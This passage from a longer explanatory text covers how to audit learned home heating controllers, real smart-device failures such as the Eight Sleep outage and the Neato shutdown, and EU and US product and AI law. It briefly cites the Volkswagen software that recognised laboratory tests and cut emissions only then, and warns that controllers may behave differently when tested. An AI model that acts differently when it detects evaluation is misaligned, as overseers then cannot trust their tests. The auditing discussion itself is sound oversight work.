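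Every other privacy measure removes some evidence. Storing only whether there was motion in each hour would prevent anyone from counting the night feeds, but also from rerunning the decision at 03:05. Temel suggests keeping everything for 24 hours, then only summaries and the full records of decisions the system has flagged. This is sensible for a robot that records gigabytes a day, but in the nursery it would lose the most important entries, because nothing in the readings of a still room would cause the controller to flag them.

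### Auditing without the maker's help

If the maker kept no record or refuses to share it, the auditor has to infer the device's goal from its behaviour, just as the controller had to infer the household's. Again, many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

The simplest method is to add sensors. A thermometer by the cot and a power meter on each panel, left for three weeks, would show how warm the nursery gets and at what temperature the heater comes on. Comparing the cot thermometer with the temperature in the app would reveal a badly placed sensor. But if the nursery drops to 17 °C every night, the measurements can't show whether the system has a goal that favours low bills or has learned the wrong preference.

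The best-known audit of this kind was of diesel Volkswagens. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars with gas analysers on board and measured nitrogen oxides at many times the legal limit, although the cars had passed their laboratory tests. The measurements did not show why the results differed. The reason became public in September 2015, after Volkswagen admitted to US regulators that the cars' software recognised the laboratory test and reduced emissions only then.

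Network traffic gives evidence about where a decision comes from. The contents are usually encrypted, but an auditor can still log at the home's router which servers the device contacts, when, and how much data passes. If a message arrives just before 18:00 on every evening when the heaters cut out, and on no other evening, the auditor can block the connection. If the heaters then stay on, the command came from outside, probably on behalf of the energy supplier. This strongly suggests whose interests the device serves, though it doesn't reveal how the controller weighs them. Blocking the connection for a whole night also tests the device's fallback behaviour, and the only drawback is discomfort that night.

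Staged situations come closest to testing the goal itself. To test whether the controller aims at an average temperature across rooms, the auditor closes the doors and warms the living room with a separate heater. A controller that aims at an average will cut the nursery's heating, while one that controls each room separately will leave it roughly unchanged. To test whether the heating depends on motion, the auditor compares still nights with nights when a fan moves a ribbon in front of the sensor. Because the weather varies, the auditor should group the nights in pairs and toss a coin to decide which night in each pair gets the ribbon. If the ribbon made no difference, the probability that the still night would be colder in all six pairs would be only $1/2^6 = 1/64$.

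These tests can check only explanations that somebody has thought of. The controller may also learn from the test and heat the family's home differently afterwards, so the auditor should use a spare unit or restore the old settings when the test is over. Software can also behave differently when it recognises a test, as it did in the Volkswagens.

The EU's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives owners another way to audit a device. As adopted, it entitles the user of a connected product to the data the product generates, free of charge and, where relevant and feasible, continuously. The user can also have the maker send the data to someone else, such as a consumer organisation. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must give users direct access to the data by design, where relevant and technically feasible.

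For the heating, this should cover temperatures, motion readings, dial turns and the commands to the panels. The recitals exclude information that a company derives from such data with complex proprietary algorithms, so the right probably doesn't cover the occupancy estimate, the learned preferences or the scores of the rejected commands. The right therefore provides roughly the data an auditor could have collected with added sensors, but it also covers the months before anybody became suspicious. It applies only to data that the maker designed the product to make retrievable, so there is little to request if the controller discards its readings. Makers can also withhold trade secrets in exceptional cases, and small companies are largely exempt. The right belongs to whoever owns or rents the product, which may exclude the adult who gets up at night. Other laws determine whether a maker has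 to keep decision logs.

### Eight Sleep, 20 October 2025

Reports of devices that went wrong in real homes rarely include any of this evidence. *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends a test that still helps to sort them. For each suspected cause, investigators ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. If the suspected cause is a learned controller, they ask whether the outcome would have happened had the same device run a fixed program instead.

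The American company Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools with water, and a base that raises the sleeper's head and legs. A learned program called Autopilot adjusts both during the night. It runs largely on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and in October 2025 the owner's app also connected to the bed through those servers.

The trouble began at 02:48 US Eastern time, when many owners were asleep. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains internet addresses for one of its databases. One copy of a program was unusually delayed and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to step in. They had restored the address by 05:25, but follow-on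 faults in other services lasted until 17:20.

During an AWS outage, owners lost control of their smart beds. Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025) reports that the beds stayed at their last active setting, and that one was stuck nine degrees above room temperature. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes an owner whose girlfriend's side "set itself to 110 f" (43 °C) and would not turn down. Another owner could not change the morning alarm. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some people were stuck in a sitting position. Gizmodo suggested that owners could unplug the bed and lie down, but conceded that this does little for a bed stuck at an angle. One owner who unplugged a bed found that it kept switching on and off after a restart.

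The chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised that evening and promised to work around the clock on an outage mode. The company began shipping it the next day, and by then reported that all its systems had recovered. An earlier server fault, in June, had also kept at least one owner awake.

Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes Backup Mode, which runs when the bed can't reach the company's servers. The app connects to the bed over Bluetooth, so the owner can still turn the bed on or off, change the temperature, lay the base flat and silence an alarm. Autopilot stays off because it can't detect sleep phases without the servers. The bedtime schedule doesn't start, and nobody can set a new alarm. The bed stores its data and sends it later.

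Backup Mode fixes the worst of the problem, which was that a person in an overheated bed could do nothing except unplug it. A bed that loses Wi-Fi for five minutes switches to Backup Mode by itself, but when the cloud fails, the company's incident team has to enable the mode for the affected beds. An owner who wakes up hot during a cloud failure still has to wait for the team to act.

Nothing in these accounts shows that Autopilot made a bad decision. Owners would still have lost control if the same servers had sent fixed temperatures instead of learned ones. The causes were a cloud failure and a design that had no fallback. Testing the bed for an evening with the router unplugged would have exposed the missing fallback before any customer did. The bed at 43 °C is harder to explain. It may have kept following its last command, its heater may have failed, or Autopilot may have chosen a high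 setting just before the connection broke. A record of the last command, with its time and origin, would show which happened, but the public accounts do not include one.

### Atomi and Neato

On 11 July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of internet-connected electric heaters, the product closest to the one in the example home. CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) covers about 99,400 heaters in the United States and another 10,700 in Canada. The heaters could turn on by themselves. The company, Atomi Smart, had received one report of this and no reports of injury. Owners got a refund after they cut the power cord and sent in a photograph of it.

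The notice doesn't give a cause. A faulty relay, a software error, a forgotten timer or a command sent to the wrong heater could all have caused the same event. The notice also doesn't mention a learned controller, so we have no reason to count the case as a failure of AI. It was a "fast track" recall, in which a company acts quickly and the Commission's staff make no preliminary finding that the product is defective. This gets dangerous heaters out of homes sooner, but it also means the public may never learn what was wrong with them.

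The single report is weak evidence of how often the fault occurred. A heater can come on in an empty room and go off again without anyone seeing it, and an owner who does notice may blame a family member. If one event in a hundred led to a report, there were about a hundred events.

Owners of Neato's robot vacuum cleaners lost the ability to control them from the app, although the devices had not malfunctioned. Neato Robotics, an American company owned by the German group Vorwerk, closed in 2023. According to Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned*, Vorwerk first said that the cloud services would continue for at least five years. In 2025 Neato told customers that the services would end that autumn because newer security standards and regulations made it impossible to run the old systems safely.

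The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in April, after complaints from consumers, into whether the shutdown was a misleading and aggressive commercial practice. It argued that shutting down the software of a device in full working order radically changes the product. Neato Robotics disputed how much owners had lost, maintaining in *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe* that the vacuum cleaners still worked manually. It offered a replacement to customers who had bought one since May 2023 and had used the cloud features.

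Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Vorwerk* reports that the case ended on 19 November 2026, when the authority accepted a wider offer and made it binding. The company's press release, APA-OTS's *Neato erweitert Kompensationsprogramm für Kundinnen und Kunden in ganz Europa* (2026), gives the terms. Private customers anywhere in Europe who bought a Neato on or after 1 October 2020 can register until 31 March 2027 and must return the device undamaged. Vorwerk replaces newer models for free and gives owners of older ones a €500 voucher towards a Vorwerk product. It also guarantees digital services and security updates for the replacement model for at least ten years.

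As the case shows, a device's behaviour can get worse even when the device itself has not changed. A laboratory that tested a Neato in 2022 would have certified functions that the owner lost three years later.

### Cases where a learned decision was at fault

The clearest household example of a fault caused by learning is the Nest thermostat in Yang and Newman's interviews that treated a pregnant daughter's visit as a habit. An ordinary programmable thermostat would have kept to its old schedule. Learning did not cause the problem for the Nest owner in Arizona whose home became too warm while he was working. Auto-Away followed a fixed rule about movement, which a product without machine learning could also use.

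ThermoCoach, a research system that emailed proposed schedules to households, nearly made a worse mistake. It classified a house as empty when only rabbits were inside and proposed a schedule that would have left the house hot, but the owner rejected it.

The best-documented case of a learned judgement going wrong is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the class changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. This failure resulted from both the misclassification and a rule that engineers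 had written for handling it. The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone.

| Case | Did a learned decision contribute? | Kind of failure | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Sleep beds | No sign of it | Cloud failure, no fallback | Owners' posts, company statements |
| Atomi heaters | No sign of it | Unknown, electrical or software | One report to the company |
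| Neato vacuum cleaners | No | A company ended a service | Complaints, a regulator's case |
| Nest and the visiting daughter | Yes | Wrong preference | An interview |
| ThermoCoach and the rabbits | Yes, but the owner stopped it | Wrong estimate of who was home | A research trial |
| Uber test car | Yes, with other causes | Misclassification | Vehicle data and an official investigation |

Researchers found the two household cases of faulty learning by asking. Neither involved an injury or would have drawn much news coverage.

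### What the incident databases count

Anyone who wants to know how often learning devices fail can consult the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm in which an AI system may have played a part. Events usually enter it through press coverage. Its *Incident 1243*, on the Eight Sleep outage, relies on two news articles and a post by the chief executive, and contains no logs. An automatic classifier listed the main cause as "AI", which AWS's own account contradicts.

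The press reports have errors too. Dexerto, one of the two outlets in the entry, wrote that AWS had restored normal operations by about six in the morning. The first database recovered at roughly that time, but the disruption lasted another eleven hours. A reader of the entry would probably conclude that a learned algorithm had overheated the beds during a short outage.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news and uses software to write explanations of them. The monitor's entry *Vorwerk Investigated for Disabling AI Services in Neato Robot Vacuums* classes the end of Neato's cloud service as an AI incident, on the grounds that a robot vacuum cleaner is an AI system and its owners suffered a loss. This classification may suit a study of consumer harm, but anyone who uses the monitor's total to measure AI's reliability will count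 a business decision as a malfunction. The page carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

US recall notices have the opposite bias. The CPSC records fires, burns and other physical dangers, whatever their cause, and doesn't sort them by whether the product learns. Its notices give the number of units sold, which the other two entries lack. Adding up the three sources would make no sense, because the Eight Sleep entry is one incident that affected an unknown number of beds, the Neato entry is one investigation, and the Atomi notice covers about 110,000 heaters with one reported event.

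Even deaths are hard to count consistently. *Robot Accident Investigation* searched the US workplace safety regulator's accident records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. A US research institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many deaths in a shorter period. Both figures come from workplaces, where employers must report serious accidents, but nobody has to report that a heater keeps a bedroom too cold. The researchers knew of a shopping-mall robot that had bruised a child's leg only because a national newspaper covered it.

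These sources contain almost no reports of discomfort or wasted energy. Suppose a software update causes one in ten of the maker's 100,000 homes to keep a room three degrees too warm at night. At the 1.1 kWh a night calculated earlier for one room, those homes would waste 11 megawatt-hours every night, and no database would record it. The Nest owners who were wrong about what their thermostats were doing found out only because researchers had asked them to look.

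Makers and regulators could look for such faults in the same way, by visiting a random sample of homes each winter to measure temperature and power use and ask the occupants a few questions. If a fault affects 2% of homes, a sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one affected home ($1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$). The visitors would also need the decision record to recognise the fault.

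## What the law requires makers to show

Few makers would pay to look for hidden faults in a random sample of homes unless they were required to. In the European Union, what a maker has to prove about a learned controller depends largely on whether the controller is a "safety component" under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk AI systems. AI in a product normally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

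### When a heating controller is a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Whatever its purpose, it also qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property.

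Recital 7, which gives the reasons for the amendment, discusses only the AI's purpose. It excludes AI intended solely for functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Article 6(1a) contains a similar exclusion, but under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. Because the articles are binding and the recital only explains them, selling the scheduler as a comfort feature does not settle whether it is excluded.

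Whether the learned scheduler is a safety component therefore depends on what happens when it is wrong. If the home has no runtime guard and the scheduler classifies a nursery as empty while a baby is asleep there, the room would cool from 19 °C to below 13 °C in eight hours when it is 0 °C outside. That could endanger the baby, so the scheduler would be a safety component. If an independent guard keeps the room between 16 and 24 °C, the same error causes an uncomfortable night, and the scheduler probably isn't a safety component. The separation that keeps the scheduler in software class A therefore also helps keep it from being a safety component.

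The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this reading, although they date from May, before the amendment. They exclude a learned heating schedule if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. A footnote adds that thermostats and smart door locks may still qualify, depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly around children.

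The guard is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. But the AI Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The guard is a few lines of code that compare a temperature with 24 °C, so it is not an AI system. If the maker replaced that code with a model trained to predict overheating, the guard would become an AI safety component.

The European Commission counts incorrect outputs, drift and misclassification as failures, which covers the case of the sleeping baby. A controller that keeps the home's average at 19 °C, as its maker specified, but leaves the nursery at 15 °C is harder to classify, because it has not failed in the ordinary sense. The Commission also mentions programming errors, which might include giving the controller the wrong goal.

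The text is inconsistent about danger to property. The definition of a safety component includes it, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A comfort scheduler that could at worst freeze the landlord's pipes would be a safety component under the definition but apparently not under Article 6.

### Why the panel heaters probably escape

The other condition for high-risk status is that the product needs a third-party conformity assessment under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, according to the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, and makers of many products can carry it out themselves.

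A panel heater without a radio falls under the Low Voltage Directive, which is not in Annex I. Adding Wi-Fi brings it under the Radio Equipment Directive, which Annex I does list. But the European Commission notes that makers of radio equipment can assess its safety without an outside body. Some may need one for other reasons, such as the use of radio spectrum. Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count if the only reason for it is a risk unrelated to health and safety.

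The heaters would therefore probably not count as high-risk, even if the maker left out the guard and the scheduler could let a baby get dangerously cold. This is an odd result for a law meant to sort AI by risk, and it happens because the Act relies on older product laws to determine which products need outside scrutiny. Those laws let makers assess ordinary electric heaters themselves.

A gas boiler is different, because an outside body has to examine its design before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI that tunes a gas appliance's combustion to save energy. The AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving energy is not a safety function. A boiler with this AI would probably meet both conditions.

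### What a high-risk system has to prove

For the boiler, the main duties would look like this.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What the boiler's maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against thresholds set in advance | Fix the highest acceptable carbon monoxide level before testing, and consider children in the home |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Describe the system, including what it is designed to optimise | Record how it weighs gas savings against a stable flame |
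| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Record relevant events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Save the flame and gas readings from before each shutdown |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people monitor the system, override it and stop it in a safe state | Fit a control that closes the gas valve |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Declare the accuracy, withstand errors and control feedback loops | State how often the model misjudges the flame |

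The documentation duty would also be useful for ordinary heating. A maker would have to write down what the controller optimises, and so disclose to the authorities that it aims for an average temperature across rooms. The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after sale and whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. A scheduler that lowers the heat and then treats an untouched dial as approval has such a loop.

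Other duties have gaps. Makers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a record that stays inside the boiler might not count. The Act also requires "deployers" to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, but its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal purposes. Nobody at home has a legal duty to watch the boiler, so its built-in protections matter more.

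These duties apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally provided. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under recital 39, the exemption extends to later units of the same product model, so a boiler that first goes on sale in July 2028 could stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. It is unclear from the text whether retraining the AI model counts as a significant design change.

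### The dispute over machinery

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as gas appliances. For products in Section B, such as cars, the EU has to write equivalent duties into each sector's laws.

The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) through a delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law without passing a new one. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks.

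The move hardly affects panel heaters, because the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. The regulation does cover electrically operated furniture, which should include a bed with motors that raise the sleeper's head. If a learned system stops those motors when it detects a trapped arm, that system could well be high-risk, because the regulation always requires an outside assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning.

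The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), which deals with the effects on Northern Ireland, says relatively few machines are likely to meet both high-risk conditions at present.

Legislators moved machinery out of Section A because they thought the AI Act and the machinery law might overlap. The two laws do overlap somewhat, because both require makers to assess risks and keep records of safety software. But the AI Act already lets makers combine this work in ways listed in recital 37 of the same amendment. The new Article 2(13) also lets the Commission limit duties that a Section A law already covers equally well. Both options would have been available if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the overlap is a reason to simplify the rules but a weak reason to move machinery out.

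In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the move leaves a gap in protection. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian, so the emergency brake never engages, and there is no record of why.

This gap is smaller than it sounds because the AI Act's product duties had not yet started to apply to machinery, and they now start on 2 August 2028 for Section A products as well. The general postponement delays workers' protection by a year. The move delays it further only if the delegated act is late, because the AI Act's duties would not apply to machines in the meantime.

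From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving safety software to be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Ståhl and Romani's claim that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is therefore too strong. The recorded data might supply the missing record in the forklift case. However, a model that the maker trained and then froze may not count as self-evolving, and the regulation has no counterpart to the AI Act's detailed rules on training data.

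The list of duties to transfer better supports the unions' case. It includes the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It omits Article 26, under which employers must assign competent people to oversee high-risk AI and tell workers before using it. Workers could lose these protections for machinery even if the Commission meets its deadline. The omission doesn't affect a bed at home, because Article 26 never applied to private users.

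### Laws that still cover a comfort-only heater

A controller outside the high-risk category must still comply with other EU laws. Besides the electrical safety rules, three of these laws matter most for the example home. The dates given are those in the laws as adopted.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) | Dangers to consumers that more specific safety laws leave out | Since 13 December 2024 |
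| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Security of connected devices and their software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Compensation for harm from defective products | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, consumer products must be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. Makers must analyse the risks, considering factors that include children's needs and, where relevant, a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The heater's maker should therefore examine what the scheduler might learn, although no outside body has to check the analysis before sale. It is less clear whether a heater that stays off presents a risk under the regulation. A regulator could argue that it does, because parents rely on it to keep the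 nursery warm.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess security risks and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Smart locks and baby monitors face stricter assessment rules than an ordinary heater. The Act also covers a maker's remote software if the device needs it to perform a function, and essential functions must stay available even after an incident. This could arguably apply to an outage like the one that affected Eight Sleep's beds. However, securing a device does not ensure that its scheduler learns the right temperature.

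The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. They still have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. Software counts as a product, and courts have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

Suppose the scheduler learns 15 °C from the week at the grandparents' home, the guard fails, and the baby becomes ill from the cold. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A maker who can still update the scheduler would therefore find it hard to argue that the device was safe when it left the factory.

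The directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the controller's record for the night in question, if the family presents a plausible case. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. A court can also presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that its explanation is likely.

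The disclosure rule does not oblige makers to create a decision log. The directive also does not cover ordinary discomfort or a high heating bill. A family whose nursery stayed at 17 °C all winter would have no claim under it, although they might have one against the seller if the heating did not work as promised in the contract. EU countries have to pass their own laws to apply the directive, so court procedures will differ.

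### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The CPSC, the safety agency that announced the Atomi recall, does not approve heaters before sale. It can impose safety standards under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, but it must rely on a voluntary industry standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. Companies must report certain dangerous defects, usually within 24 hours, and often agree to a recall with the agency. The system therefore relies more on evidence from products already in homes than on proof before sale.

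In January 2026 three senators asked the CPSC how it would protect children from harms posed by AI in toys. According to *Playtime with AI* (2026), their concerns included creativity, relationships and the collection of sensitive information. In February the agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* (2026) that the CPSC deals with physical injury and has no authority over mental or emotional harm. He said the agency would use its existing powers to act on credible physical risks from products with AI, and that it looked to industry to write the standards.

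Under this approach, the CPSC could act if a heater with learned behaviour burned someone, just as it could with an ordinary heater. It could probably also act if a heater malfunctioned and let a baby become dangerously cold. Its remit would not cover a schedule that favours one adult's comfort or keeps the nursery at a safe but unpleasant 17 °C.

Feldman also reported that the agency's data showed no injuries to children from the use of AI in toys. This is weak evidence that learned products are safe, because injury reports, like recall notices, may not show whether a product learns. The agency has since taken steps on AI in its own work. It appointed a chief AI officer in October (CPSC, *News Releases*, 2026), and its AI strategy describes using the technology to identify hazards.

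Injured people in the United States can also sue, mostly under state law. American courts already let them demand relevant company documents before trial, so a family there could ask for the controller's log much as a European family could under the new directive.
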